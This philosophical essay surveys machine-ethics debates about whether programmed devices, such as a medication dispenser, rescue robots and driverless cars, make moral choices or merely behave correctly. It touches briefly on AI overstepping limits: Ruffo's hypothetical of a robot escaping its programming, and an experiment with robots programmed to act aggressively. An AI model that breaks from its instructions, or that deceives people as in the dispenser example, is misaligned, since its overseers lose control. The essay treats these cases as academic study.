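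In 2007 the Andersons still planned to test such a system against people. Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed in 2000 that a judge should compare descriptions of how a human and a machine behaved in the same dilemma. The machine passes unless the judge picks it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. The Andersons thought ordinary human conduct was too low a standard and preferred to compare the machine with a trained ethicist. Until somebody ran such a test, the case for the reminder system rested on the 14 refusals and an analogy between refusing treatment and ignoring a reminder.

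One might also question the step from health-care workers to robots. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho argues that some of the reasons that can justify paternalism (interfering with people against their will for their own good) come from the goodwill that people expect of one another as fellow human beings. On this view, a robot without feelings or a sense of self lacks those reasons, so the same interference can be permissible for a human but not for a robot. If Ho is right, a program could agree with the ethicists on all 18 cases and still be wrong to contact the doctor.

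### Correct according to whom?

The phrase "ethically correct" presupposes an agreed ethical standard. A critic may doubt that one exists and suggest that the program merely learned the opinions of a few bioethicists. The Andersons deny that ethics is relative to a society and point out that disagreement over abortion does not make every view of it equally correct.

The Andersons' more practical reply is to begin with medicine. Doctors, insurers and hospital ethics boards have had to settle real cases, so specialists have discussed these at length, and the Andersons saw a consensus beginning to emerge. They suggest that medicine also has the advantage of an ethically defensible goal, the best possible health of the patient. A business may aim only to make as much money as possible, in which case ethics can only limit how it does so.

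Even in medicine the consensus may be weaker than this suggests. The version of the principle in Scientific American omits the condition about autonomy, so the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. If a lucid patient who understands the risk decides to skip her heart tablet, the robot should leave her alone under the 2007 principle, but under the later one it should challenge her if harm would follow. The change may only be a simplification for a magazine, but it would matter a great deal to a patient which version the robot followed.

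The Andersons would not let a machine decide autonomously where ethicists disagree. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* objects that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows. Switching off the dispenser, for example, guarantees that it won't phone the daughter at nine o'clock. In 2005, Rzepka and Araki, two researchers at Hokkaido University, proposed searching the web for what people have considered acceptable and applying statistics to the results, instead of relying on expert agreement. The Andersons suspected that users would want a machine to behave better than average.

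### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The Andersons describe their reminder system using terms from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor classifies machines by the role ethics plays in what they do.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* can also make such judgements, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult.

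The dispenser is an ethical impact agent, and it would become an implicit ethical agent if its makers built in a maximum dose. The Andersons claimed that their reminder system minimally qualified as an explicit ethical agent within its narrow domain. Two years later, Moor still regarded a sophisticated explicit ethical agent as futuristic.

The correctness view suits implicit agents because their ethics is built into the design, and an inspector can check whether the machine carries it out. Moor would test explicit agents more as one examines a person, by asking a robot to justify its decisions and judging whether its justifications were as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. A robot might be competent in some areas and poor in others. Competence alone would not settle whether to let it decide, since a woman may reasonably prefer to choose her own dinner even if a robot would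 choose well.

Moor says that explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. This sounds like a claim about motives, but he doesn't think they need to be conscious. A chess program isn't conscious, he argues, and it plays well because it gets the right information and processes it well. This supports the idea that a machine could find the right action the way it finds a good move, but gives less support to the idea that it could make a good choice. A chess move is equally strong whatever the player's reasons, whereas we judge the neighbour's telephone call differently once we learn that she enjoys stirring up trouble.

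Moor proposes to understand such robots through what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps to predict what it will do. He applies the same stance to a word processor that "believes" we have misspelt a word. Someone who holds the correctness view could talk this way about the dispenser and still deny that it has reasons of its own. They could also accept Moor's advice about blame, which is that we can hold such a robot causally responsible and repair or reprogram it if it malfunctions.

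*Implementations in Machine Ethics* objects that Moor never defines a moral agent, and notes that people could dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all.

### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do give a definition, the undemanding one that seemed to include the dispenser because its calls can do good or evil. But the definition applies only to agents, and a system must meet three conditions to be an agent. It must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus. And it must be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it operates.

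Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. Donald Michie's Menace, a machine from the early 1960s that learned to play noughts and crosses, is an example. It consists of some 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face, containing coloured beads that stand for moves. The operator chooses each move by drawing a bead at random, then removes the beads for Menace's moves after a loss or adds more of them after a win, so Menace gradually stops losing. Someone who watches only a series of games sees the machine change how it plays, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. It is not an agent at the level of someone who can also see the beads and the operator's instructions, because that observer sees a fixed procedure for updating the boxes.

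The dispenser never changes its rule, so it isn't adaptable even for a patient who knows only its chimes and calls. A dispenser that learned to chime when the patient usually answers would be in the same position as Menace.

In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is morally accountable for the good or evil it is the source of. To be morally responsible, it would also need intentions, consciousness and other mental attitudes. Floridi gives the example of a search-and-rescue dog, for which the search is a game. The dog is not morally responsible for finding a missing walker, but it is the source of a good action, so he calls it a moral agent. Critics object that nothing can be a moral agent unless we could in principle put it on trial. Floridi replies that this wrongly reduces all talk of what agents should do to questions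 of responsibility.

Ho, who calls this conception of agency behaviourist, gives a case that supports it. He says that a moral robot that sees a girl drowning and does nothing is morally faulty, because it fails to do what the reasons in the situation require, whether or not it can think about them. Similarly, if her father dived in without thinking, the reasons would still justify his action.

Floridi and Sanders agree with the correctness view that machines of this kind do not deserve praise or blame, but they still judge them in moral terms. They treat morality as a threshold. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and morally evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were 10 mg of a drug each morning, a learning dispenser that released 20 mg once in ten years would be evil, even if the cause was a worn catch. In the terms used here, the dispenser behaved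 incorrectly by a moral standard, and the inspector would find this out by comparing its log with the limit. Anyone who takes the standard of correctness from morality therefore disagrees with Floridi and Sanders mostly about vocabulary.

Their vocabulary does affect people, though. Floridi counts it as an advantage that we can stop looking for a guilty individual whenever something evil happens, because sometimes the source is not a human being or a group of them. This might help a manufacturer avoid blame, but Floridi says that responsibility still needs analysis, especially that of people who create new agents.

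*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* resists the theory in a way that serves the people a machine might harm, whether or not that is its aim. It distinguishes the user's view of a machine from the designer's. If the machine cannot modify the table of rules that controls it, then from the designer's view it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. A patient who has never seen the table might take the machine for an agent, but that hardly excuses the designer.

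## The argument that programmed devices make no moral choices (2006–2021)

Floridi and Sanders could call a machine a moral agent without claiming that it had reasons for anything it did. Several authors thought that this attributed too much to machines and too little responsibility to their makers. Their objections supplied much of the support for premise 2, the claim that a pre-programmed device does not settle between options for reasons of its own. Some argue that the machine lacks something internal that moral choice requires, and others that its rules came from someone else. These are separate arguments, because a person who follows someone else's advice also gets a rule from outside but may still have reasons for following it.

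### An intending to act

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson, a scholar of technology and society at the University of Virginia, starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly use to distinguish an action from a mere movement.

1. An agent has beliefs, desires and an intending to act, which together give it a reason for acting.
2. Something happens outwardly. For example, the agent moves its body.
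3. The agent's internal state causes the movement and directs it at some state of the world.
4. The movement has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson thinks that computers can plausibly meet the last four conditions. For example, a timer inside the pill dispenser runs out, the machine dials the daughter, her telephone rings across town, and a sick woman gets to hospital. But in Johnson's view computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. Even if we came to describe some of their states as mental, she argues, none would be an intention to act, because that arises from an agent's freedom.

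The fallback matters because people describe machines in mental terms, as Moor did with the word processor that "believes" we have misspelt a word. Without disputing such descriptions, Johnson can still say that nothing in the dispenser corresponds to the neighbour's decision to ring. But her argument then depends heavily on freedom, and she takes her idea of it from traditional moral philosophy, in which people act while other things behave from necessity. Anyone who doubts that people are free in that way will want to know why she distinguishes so sharply between the neighbour and the dispenser.

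Johnson also thinks it is a mistake to put computers outside morality. A falling branch behaves from necessity, and so does the dispenser once the nurse has switched it on, but people designed and installed the dispenser for a purpose. She therefore calls computers moral entities, though not moral agents. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, retells her example of a landmine. Once soldiers have laid it, the mine is far from its designers and goes off when someone steps on it, but it is there only because people put it there. They would still be responsible if the mine assessed its surroundings before exploding, since people would have developed the rules for that decision too.

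Johnson wants us to evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together. This conflicts with step 5 of the correctness view, at least if that step limits the inspector to the device. A mine that explodes at the pressure stated in its specification behaves correctly, but an inspector who checked only this would miss most of what matters about the mine.

### A door and a mousetrap

*Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) compares a person who opens a door for someone carrying a package with a door that opens when a sensor detects that someone. The package gets through just as easily either way, but only the person does a good deed. Sharkey (2017) explains in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?* that Johnson and Miller call computers "human-tethered" because what a computer does always depends on the people who designed it, so nobody can offload responsibility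 onto the machine.

The example is convincing, but the door's tether to its designer doesn't explain why the door deserves no praise. Suppose a tree had grown so that stepping on one of its roots made a branch swing a gate open. Nobody designed the tree, so it is tethered to no one, yet it deserves no more praise than the door. Both lack the intention that Johnson's first condition requires. We can use the tether to find whom to praise instead, perhaps an architect who thought about people with their hands full.

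Sharkey quotes Johnson and Miller as holding that there is "no truth to be uncovered" about whether computers are moral agents, so they may not have meant the tether as a discovery about machines. They see a dispute between researchers who want to promote computer models of morality and critics who fear that calling computers moral agents will distance people from their responsibility. If that is right, part of the case against machine agency is a recommendation about how to talk. The recommendation may be good, but somebody with other purposes could decline it without making a mistake, and premise 2 is supposed to state a fact about the dispenser.

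In *The ethics of designing artificial agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) hold that the designer is fully responsible for a machine that cannot modify its table of rules. They argue that the designer keeps "strong" responsibility even if the machine can modify the whole table and has technical counterparts of learning and intentionality. This may well be true, but a designer's responsibility doesn't show that the machine has none. If I hire a killer, he and I are both fully responsible for the murder.

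To defend premise 2 by appealing to the origin of a machine's rules, one therefore has to rule out the machine's own share. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, tries to do this with a test that starts from the example of a mousetrap. The trap's rule is to monitor the pressure on the trigger and snap shut if it passes a threshold. Nobody thinks the trap deserves praise for catching a mouse, and Hew says this is because people supplied the rule. The general test is as follows.

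1. Call the device S, and find everything that supplied S with its rules. Call any one of these suppliers S′.
2. Find whatever supplied S′ with its rules, call that S″, and carry on backwards in the same way along every branch.
3. If every chain S, S′, S″ and so on reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human who is outside the systems before it in the chain, then S is not a moral agent. The humans at the ends of the chains hold all the responsibility for S.

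For the dispenser, each chain has one step, because the makers wrote the waiting times and the nurse entered the doses. If the makers had used another program to write the dispenser's code, one chain would be a step longer but would still end with a person. Hew argues that the same is true of self-modifying code and machine learning, because the part of the program that makes the changes stays as a programmer wrote it.

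Hew argues that responsibility does not dwindle as the chain of machines gets longer. A mousetrap built by the last of a thousand machines, each of which built the next, is no different from one that a person put together at a bench. It deserves no more praise, and if the machines in between only assembled parts by a fixed procedure, they took on none of the responsibility. This seems right, and it means that a manufacturer cannot escape responsibility by adding machines to the chain.

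The test works less well for people. A woman gets many of her rules from other humans, such as parents and teachers, so she seems to fail it. Hew avoids this by counting an adult in her right mind among the suppliers of her own rules, so that one chain of suppliers runs from her back to herself without end. But this assumes what the test needs to explain, which is what makes her a supplier of her own rules when the dispenser is not, and whether her upbringing leaves room for it.

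Taken literally, the test is also too lenient. If two dispensers could each reset the other's waiting time, one chain of suppliers would run back and forth between them without ever reaching a human. Neither would then fail the test, though the pair is no more praiseworthy than a single dispenser. Hew could answer that a programmer supplied the resetting procedure, and that passing the test doesn't make anything a moral agent, since the test states only a necessary condition. Both answers are fair, but they suggest that what matters is something about how a chooser relates to its rules, which a list of suppliers doesn't capture.

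### Ruffo's "legal robot"

Ruffo (2012), in *The robot, a stranger to ethics*, comes closest of these authors to stating the whole correctness view. She argues mainly against the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who believed that military robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a part of the robot's software that permits an action only if it conforms to stored rules taken from the laws of war. Ruffo denies that such a robot has anything to do with ethics.

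She argues first from Aristotle, for whom the goal of ethics is a happy life. A robot has no feelings and so no happiness to aim at. It has "only a period of use". This may disqualify the robot from Aristotelian virtue, but it doesn't show that the robot makes no choices, since a person too depressed to be happy can still choose to be kind.

Ruffo argues from Kant that a robot has no will and therefore no intentions, so its actions would not be moral in Kant's sense and "could not be immoral either". Kant's example of the self-interested shopkeeper left it unclear what to say about something with no motive at all. The shopkeeper's fair price falls short of moral worth, but on Ruffo's argument the question of moral worth doesn't arise for the dispenser's call to the daughter.

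She then argues that even under a minimal ethics, only a responsible agent can act morally, and an agent is responsible only if it was free to choose. This freedom takes more than picking between given options, as a child does when choosing between what is hidden in the left hand and the right. We often have to work out what our options are, or create them, as a student does by working hard for exams to keep several careers open. A robot selects from responses that someone gave it, using a rule "that is not chosen". These two features make the dispenser a pre-programmed device, and Ruffo treats both as reasons to deny that it chooses.

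Her example of Solomon illustrates the point about options. Two women each claim to be the mother of a baby, and Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One woman gives up her claim to save its life, and he awards the baby to her. A program told to divide disputed goods equally would have killed the child. A program with a list of possible owners would have had to pick one. Solomon's trick was on nobody's list. (A programmer who knew the story could add it, of course, but then the idea would be the programmer's.)

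So far Ruffo supports premises 1 and 2 and draws the conclusion in step 3. She approaches step 5 in discussing a report for the US Navy by Lin, Bekey and Abney. They suggest that for military robots the difference between legal and illegal is a reasonable approximation to the difference between moral and immoral. Ruffo replies that they should then call the machine a "legal robot" and drop the word "ethical". Its behaviour only meets or fails a stated standard, in this case the law.

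But she means this as a demotion, and she doesn't propose judging robots by their legality alone. She thinks the law makes a poor specification because it has gaps and contradictions. She adds that this is probably an application of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but that theorem concerns formal systems of arithmetic, and her point is better without it. She also warns that robots following general rules might commit "immoral acts" out of respect for the law, for instance by refusing to lie to protect a refugee. This seems to contradict her claim that a robot's actions cannot be immoral. The two are compatible if the warning concerns wrong actions and the claim concerns bad choices, but she uses "immoral" for both and doesn't say when she changes its meaning.

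Ruffo's most original argument concerns disobedience. If a robot could escape its programming, she writes, it might become a moral agent, but it would be behaving immorally and we would have to scrap it. If it was free and chose to follow its programming anyway, we could not tell it from an ordinary robot, so we would not recognise it as a moral agent. The second case shows only that we might fail to notice a free robot. The first assumes that disobedience is immoral, but elsewhere in the paper she says that people, including soldiers, have a moral obligation to disobey orders that would do harm. By that standard, a robot that broke its program to spare a civilian would be acting morally.

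Ruffo's comparison with slaves is more careful. An ancient slave who obeyed could have rebelled, as Spartacus did, and so remained responsible for his actions. The robot, unlike the neighbour with her sheet of instructions, cannot examine its program and decide against it. Ruffo considers the objection that human beings are equally determined by their genes and circumstances. She replies that we can at least partly escape these influences, but the objection needs a longer answer.

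### One robot to save, then two

Ruffo also asks how a robot could settle a moral dilemma except by chance, which she says would not be a moral choice. In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu presented roughly such a dilemma to a version of Winfield's "ethical zombie", the robot that rescues others from a danger zone.

The robot has a goal to reach, and a nearby area counts as a hole. A second robot, which stands in for a human, is heading for the hole. As Sharkey describes the design, the first robot contains a simulator, a model of itself and its surroundings, which predicts where both robots would end up after each possible action. The first robot combines these predictions with preferences the programmer set beforehand and acts on the result. One possible action is to block the other robot by moving across its path.

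When only one robot was heading for the hole, the rescuer could keep it out. The experimenters then sent two robots towards the hole and gave the rescuer no way to decide which to save first. Sometimes it wavered between the two paths.

A person who hesitates between two drowning swimmers may feel torn, but the robot presumably dithered only because neither rescue scored reliably higher than the other. Whether it behaved incorrectly depends on its specification. If it was required to stop any robot that was about to fall in, it failed, but if it was required to always take the action with the best predicted result, it may have done exactly what it should. A programmer could end the dithering by adding one line, such as an instruction to save the nearer robot, and would then have decided which robot to save.

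This robot is more impressive than the dispenser because its simulator lets it look ahead, but looking ahead gives it no reasons of its own. A prediction that someone will fall into a hole is a reason to act only once somebody has ranked falling in as bad, and here the programmer did the ranking. A later experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), which Sharkey also describes, shows how easily the ranking can change. A robot could detect whether another robot, again standing in for a human, was moving towards the correct one of two shells. In one version, it warned the other robot when it was going the wrong way. In a competitive version, it got to the correct shell first and kept the other robot out, and in an aggressive version, it sent the other robot to the wrong shell. The experimenters concluded that it is just as possible to program a robot to be unethical as to be ethical.

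Winfield, Blum and Liu called their rescuer "minimally ethical" and thought its behaviour matched the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky objected to the word "ethical" in a paper of 2017 whose title says that the "ethical trap" is for roboticists, not robots. According to Sharkey, they think that such language is more likely to confuse people than to educate them. They hold that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can do all of the following:

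- sense some aspects of the outside world;
- measure how acceptable the current situation is;
- reprogram itself so that it does better in future.

The last condition expresses what they call an openness to self-doubt. The rescuing robot keeps no record of its decisions or their outcomes, so if it lets a robot fall in today, it will do the same tomorrow.

These conditions can't be sufficient, and Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky don't say that they are. A thermostat that learns when a family gets up meets them, since it can sense the temperature, measure how far it is from the target and improve its own schedule. The third condition may not even be necessary. Someone whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories cannot learn from this morning's decisions, but he can still give up his seat to a stranger out of kindness. The condition seems to describe how an agent gets better at choosing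 rather than what makes a single choice good or bad. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's point about the language is stronger, because a reader who learns that a robot is "ethical" may well expect it to cope with situations that its designers never tried.

Sharkey objects to more than the language. She says that calling the hole robots ethical doesn't mean that anyone could legitimately praise or blame them. One reason is that people designed and programmed them. The other comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of mammals. Mammals avoid pain, extend this concern to their young and their companions, and feel distress when others shut them out. Capuchin monkeys working for treats have refused to continue after seeing another monkey get a better treat for the same work. A robot does not suffer if somebody removes one of its wheels, and it has even less concern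 for others.

This may be the best support for premise 2, because it explains what "reasons of its own" could mean. The neighbour has a reason to ring because she cares whether the patient dies, whereas nothing matters to the dispenser. The argument also avoids the problem about upbringing, since the neighbour's concern counts wherever it came from. But it doesn't prove that only living things can care, and Sharkey admits that it is difficult to rule out a future robot that someone trains or raises to be moral. She is sceptical because she sees no convincing example of a robot with a general understanding of right and wrong.

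### Safe machines instead of moral ones

Sharkey suggests that Winfield's work on the hole robot is really about safety rather than ethics, and that the Andersons' is about patient reminders. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) extend the point from how machines are described to what should be built. They want engineers to make safe, reliable machines, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

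Some machine ethicists had argued that robots need moral competence because they will be able to hurt people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that lawnmowers and ovens can hurt people too. Engineers put a guard over the blades, a warning light on the hob, and a sensor in a lift door so that it doesn't close on anyone, and nobody proposes giving the door moral competence. The makers of a "moral" machine should therefore explain what it does beyond preventing harm, or else call it safe.

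They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people whom it could hurt, so its trainers make sure it is gentle and reliable, but nobody asks it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, checks emergency calls for signs of a heart attack in the caller's breathing and speech. Lives depend on it, but the operator decides what to do and remains responsible. The dispenser's makers could follow this model by having the machine alert a nurse, who would decide whether to ring the daughter.

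Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that ethics concerns rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life as well as safety, and that only a very crude account would equate it with preventing harm. Their proposal therefore leaves ethical questions beyond safety to people. They say less about machines that must act before any person can.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, concentrate on those machines. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but call the general choice between safe and moral machines a false dichotomy. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky had argued that making Winfield's robot more capable, not more ethical, would help it to save everyone. Formosa and Ryan accept that better brakes and faster motors reduce the number of hard cases, but some will remain. A driverless car may have to go straight on and kill several people or swerve and kill one, with no time to ask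 a human. A robot nurse may have more patients than medicine. In such cases, telling the machine to be safe doesn't settle what it should do, because it leaves open whose safety comes first.

They add two other kinds of case. In the first, a safe robot that won't push you into a river also won't try to pull you out. In the second, safety can conflict with other values, as when a patient decides not to take her medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to make her take it every time, while the Andersons' reminder system at least gives some weight to her autonomy.

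Formosa and Ryan describe a simple car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the fewer, because its designers think this will maximise happiness. They say that the car makes an explicit, if crude, utilitarian judgement about the value of human life, and that engineers could probably build one now. They count it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's terms. But the car applies its rule just as the dispenser applies the rule about heart tablets. If anyone judged that more lives count for more than fewer, it was the engineer, who had plenty of time to think when writing the rule.

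Their reply therefore does not refute premise 2. It shows that somebody has to make a moral judgement before the car can behave acceptably, but not that the car makes one. It is a stronger objection to the idea that engineers can avoid moral questions by aiming only for safety.

### Writing the safety requirement

One way to test that hope is to write the safety requirement down and see what it leaves open.

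| Device | Safety requirement | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lift door | Never close on a person | Hardly any |
| Rescuing robot | Keep others out of the hole | Whom should it save first? |
| Reminder robot | See that the patient takes her medicine | May she refuse? |
| Car with a breath test | Do not start for a driver who has been drinking | What if she is escaping an attack? |
| Driverless car | Do not hit anyone | Whom should it protect if it cannot protect everyone? |

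The lift door supports the argument of van Wynsberghe and Robbins well. Its design rests on a value judgement, that crushing someone's arm is worse than slowing the lift, but everyone agrees with it, so an engineer can treat safety as a purely technical matter. In the other rows people's interests conflict, and engineers can't settle what the machine should do just by asking what is safe.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use their example of a car with a breath test to show how hard it is to program a machine to prevent immoral use. A couple have been drinking at home, the man becomes violent, and the woman runs to the car, which detects the alcohol and won't start. Formosa and Ryan point out that a car with no moral reasoning does no better, since it won't start either. The example counts against any fixed rule, whether it is called a moral rule or a safety rule.

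An engineer might try to keep moral words out of the requirement by using numbers. Suppose one company specifies that its car must minimise the number of people killed, and another specifies that its car must never steer towards anyone who was not already in its path. Both requirements could be checked on a test track, and neither uses the word "right" or "good". If each car then meets five people in the road, with one person in the side lane and no room to stop, the first swerves and kills one, while the second brakes, goes straight on and kills five. Both cars behave correctly by their own standards. To choose between the standards, someone has to decide whether it is worse to let five people die or to steer into a sixth, which moral philosophers have debated for decades.

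Rescue raises a similar problem. Sharkey treats the hole robot as a matter of safety, so she counts preventing harm as part of being safe. Formosa and Ryan say that a safe robot would leave you in the river, which implies that safety only requires not causing harm. The makers of a lift door can ignore this difference, but the makers of a robot that patrols a swimming pool would have to decide how much it should do to help someone it did not put in danger.

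So "safe" involves unstated moral assumptions wherever people's interests conflict, and the correctness view has the same problem. Its defenders may be right that the first car behaved correctly and made no choice, but they still need a moral argument for the standard, and the people who chose a bad standard are to blame for it. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose the standard.

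Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that machines should stay out of places where such conflicts arise. They recommend restricting the context in which a machine operates. AlphaGo's designers cannot predict its next move, for example, but the program can do no harm while it only plays the board game Go. Robbins later proposed what he calls envelopment, which for driverless cars would mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone, and that everyone outside would still be exposed to human drivers, who they think are more dangerous than driverless cars. If they are right about human drivers, confining driverless cars to zones for safety also means deciding whose safety comes first.

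## Whether an action can be right without the right reason (2012–2026)

A person can agree that machines make no good or bad choices and still call their actions right or wrong. The Andersons did both, and the narrower version of the correctness view allows this. But some philosophers think that machines' actions can't be called right either, because an action is right only if whoever performs it has a suitable reason. If they are correct, even a pill dispenser that has saved lives has never done the right thing.

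### The neighbour with a lockpick

Parthemore and Whitby (2012) wrote *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* for the conference where Ruffo presented her paper. They define a moral agent as one that people appropriately hold responsible for its actions and their consequences. They think an agent qualifies only if it produces the correct consequences (good outcomes, in this report's terms) for appropriate reasons and by appropriate means.

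An action can also fail the condition about means. Suppose the neighbour learns of the missed heart tablet by picking the patient's lock and going through her drawers. She does this out of worry, and her call gets the patient to hospital, so her reasons and the consequences are fine, but breaking in was not. The dispenser could fail in the same way. If it played a recording falsely presented as coming from the hospital, to make sure that the daughter listened, we could object to the lie without considering the dispenser's reasons. An inspector can examine the means and the consequences from outside, but the dispenser cannot meet the condition about reasons.

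Parthemore and Whitby have further conditions that would exclude the dispenser anyway. For example, they require a moral agent to be self-conscious and alive. They borrow Maturana and Varela's definition of a living system as one that continually produces its own components, which doesn't require cells or DNA. An artificial system might meet that definition one day, but the dispenser doesn't, because its parts are made in a factory.

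So far this theory covers only who can be a moral agent, not whether the dispenser's call was right. But Parthemore and Whitby add that the same combination of motives, means and consequences is essential to "doing the morally right thing". They know that utilitarians would disagree, but they treat defending the point as beyond the scope of their paper. It needs a defence because it doesn't follow from their theory of agency. Ross, for example, judged the payment of a debt without asking why the debtor paid, though he would hardly have held a man responsible without asking what the man understood.

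They soften their result by conceding that it can be appropriate, and sometimes even morally required, to treat something that isn't a moral agent as if it were one, at least to a limited extent. A patient who complains that the dispenser "shouldn't have told my daughter" may be treating it this way.

### A soldier who hates the enemy

Some philosophers who oppose autonomous weapons have argued that an action needs the right reason behind it. They object even to a hypothetical weapon that makes no mistakes and never hits a civilian, because it would kill people without understanding the reasons that justify killing them.

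They compare the weapon with two kinds of human soldier. One enlists because he hates the enemy's race, though he shoots only people whom the laws of war permit him to shoot. The other is a sociopath, who is not moved by moral reasons. Most of us would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men on purpose, even if they always behaved correctly. Like the sociopath, the weapon does not act for moral reasons, so we should be uneasy about it too. Just war theory gives this argument some support, since it requires a right intention as well as a just cause.

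These opponents think using the weapons could be permissible if it reduced mistakes enough, even though the missing reasons always count against it.

The soldiers are a persuasive example, but part of our unease surely comes from what a man like that might do when nobody is watching. We can stipulate that he will never misbehave, but it's hard to stop worrying that he might. The rest of our unease may be about the man, or the army that sent him, more than the shot. Suppose he and a reluctant comrade fire at the same enemy position at the same moment. An officer who has to report whether the firing was permissible will ask about the target and any civilians nearby, and she will reach the same answer for both men. A judgement that ignores motive is useful to her, whatever she thinks of the man who enjoyed it.

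The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine goes off under any sufficient weight, while a cleverer one could distinguish soldiers from children. On this argument, the clever mine is open to an objection that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because only the clever mine selects whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. The argument's defenders accept that sparing the children may well outweigh this objection. But if the clever mine works by a fixed rule, both mines apply tests that people wrote, and the clever mine's test is just more discriminating. It is hard to see why a more discriminating test should require reasons when the cruder one did not. The same puzzle would arise for the dispenser, which checks the pharmacist's label so that the daughter isn't called about every missed vitamin.

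### A chair and an act of generosity

In *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, Sison and Redín (2021) make the fullest case against calling a machine's behaviour right. They respond to a dispute between van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who wanted safe machines instead of moral ones, and Formosa and Ryan, who thought that some machines need moral capacities. Sison and Redín believe that both sides lacked a proper account of what a moral agent is, and they take one from Aristotle.

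On this account, moral agents are beings that can act voluntarily. A voluntary act originates in the agent, who wants something and knows what she is doing. The neighbour's call is voluntary because she wants the patient to be safe and knows whom she is ringing and why. It would not be voluntary if somebody seized her hand and used it to press the keys. If she rang the daughter believing the number was the doctor's, she would not be telling the daughter voluntarily.

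Voluntariness comes in degrees. A surgeon operating on a brain acts with full attention, while someone who scribbles a note during an unrelated phone call acts voluntarily but imperfectly. People can also be responsible for results they never wanted. Sison and Redín imagine a man who ignores every precaution and sits in the back of a driverless car on a busy highway. If the car crashes, he is responsible because he voluntarily did what made a crash likely. This reasoning lets Sison and Redín hold people responsible for what machines do without finding fault in the machine.

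They argue that machines fail both parts of the definition. A machine's power and goal come from outside it. It may work out the best means to the goal, but it can't choose the goal. It also doesn't understand what it is doing, since it only follows mechanical rules. They conclude that a machine's operations are closer to Aristotle's involuntary acts, which people do under force or in ignorance.

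The comparison with force is a little misleading. Somebody who seizes the neighbour's hand overrides her will, which gives her an excuse, but the dispenser has no will to override and needs no excuse. Sison and Redín say only that the machine's case is closer to the involuntary, and their argument works just as well if the dispenser's call is neither voluntary nor involuntary, like the fall of a branch.

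Next they explain how to judge a voluntary act. There are three criteria, in descending order of importance.

1. The *object* is what the agent does, taken as a meaningful whole. Someone opens a car door, starts the engine and drives off, and the object of all this is to steal a car. Some objects are never permissible.
2. The *intention* is the end for which the agent does it, and it should fit with a flourishing human life. One person gives money to the poor to help them, and another does it for the publicity.
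3. The *circumstances* include the time, the place, the amount and the manner. They can spoil a good act, as when someone gives away so much that he becomes a burden on other people. They can't rescue a bad one, so an expert torturer does no better than a clumsy one.

An act is good only if it passes on all three, and one failure is enough to make it evil. Sison and Redín therefore reject the Andersons' position outright: "There is no morally correct behavior independently of the agent's intention" and the circumstances. (Their "morally correct" combines what this discussion keeps apart as a right action and a good choice.)

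The malicious neighbour, who calls at nine o'clock to stir up trouble, fails this test even though the patient lives. The dispenser can't even fail, because it has no intention to assess under the second criterion. The first criterion is also hard to apply, because the dispenser closes a circuit and plays a sound file, and somebody has to understand these events before they count as calling for help or betraying a secret.

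A test on which one flaw makes the whole act evil is hard to apply to people, though. Kant's shopkeeper charges a child the fair price because it is good for business. If his intention is bad enough to count as a flaw, he acts badly whether he charges the fair price or overcharges. Yet a customer who sees him hesitate wants to tell him to charge the fair price, and he can do that immediately, even if he can't become a better man that quickly. Sison and Redín could answer that the fair price is the lesser evil. But that answer ranks the two prices while his motive stays the same, which is most of what Ross wanted the word "right" for.

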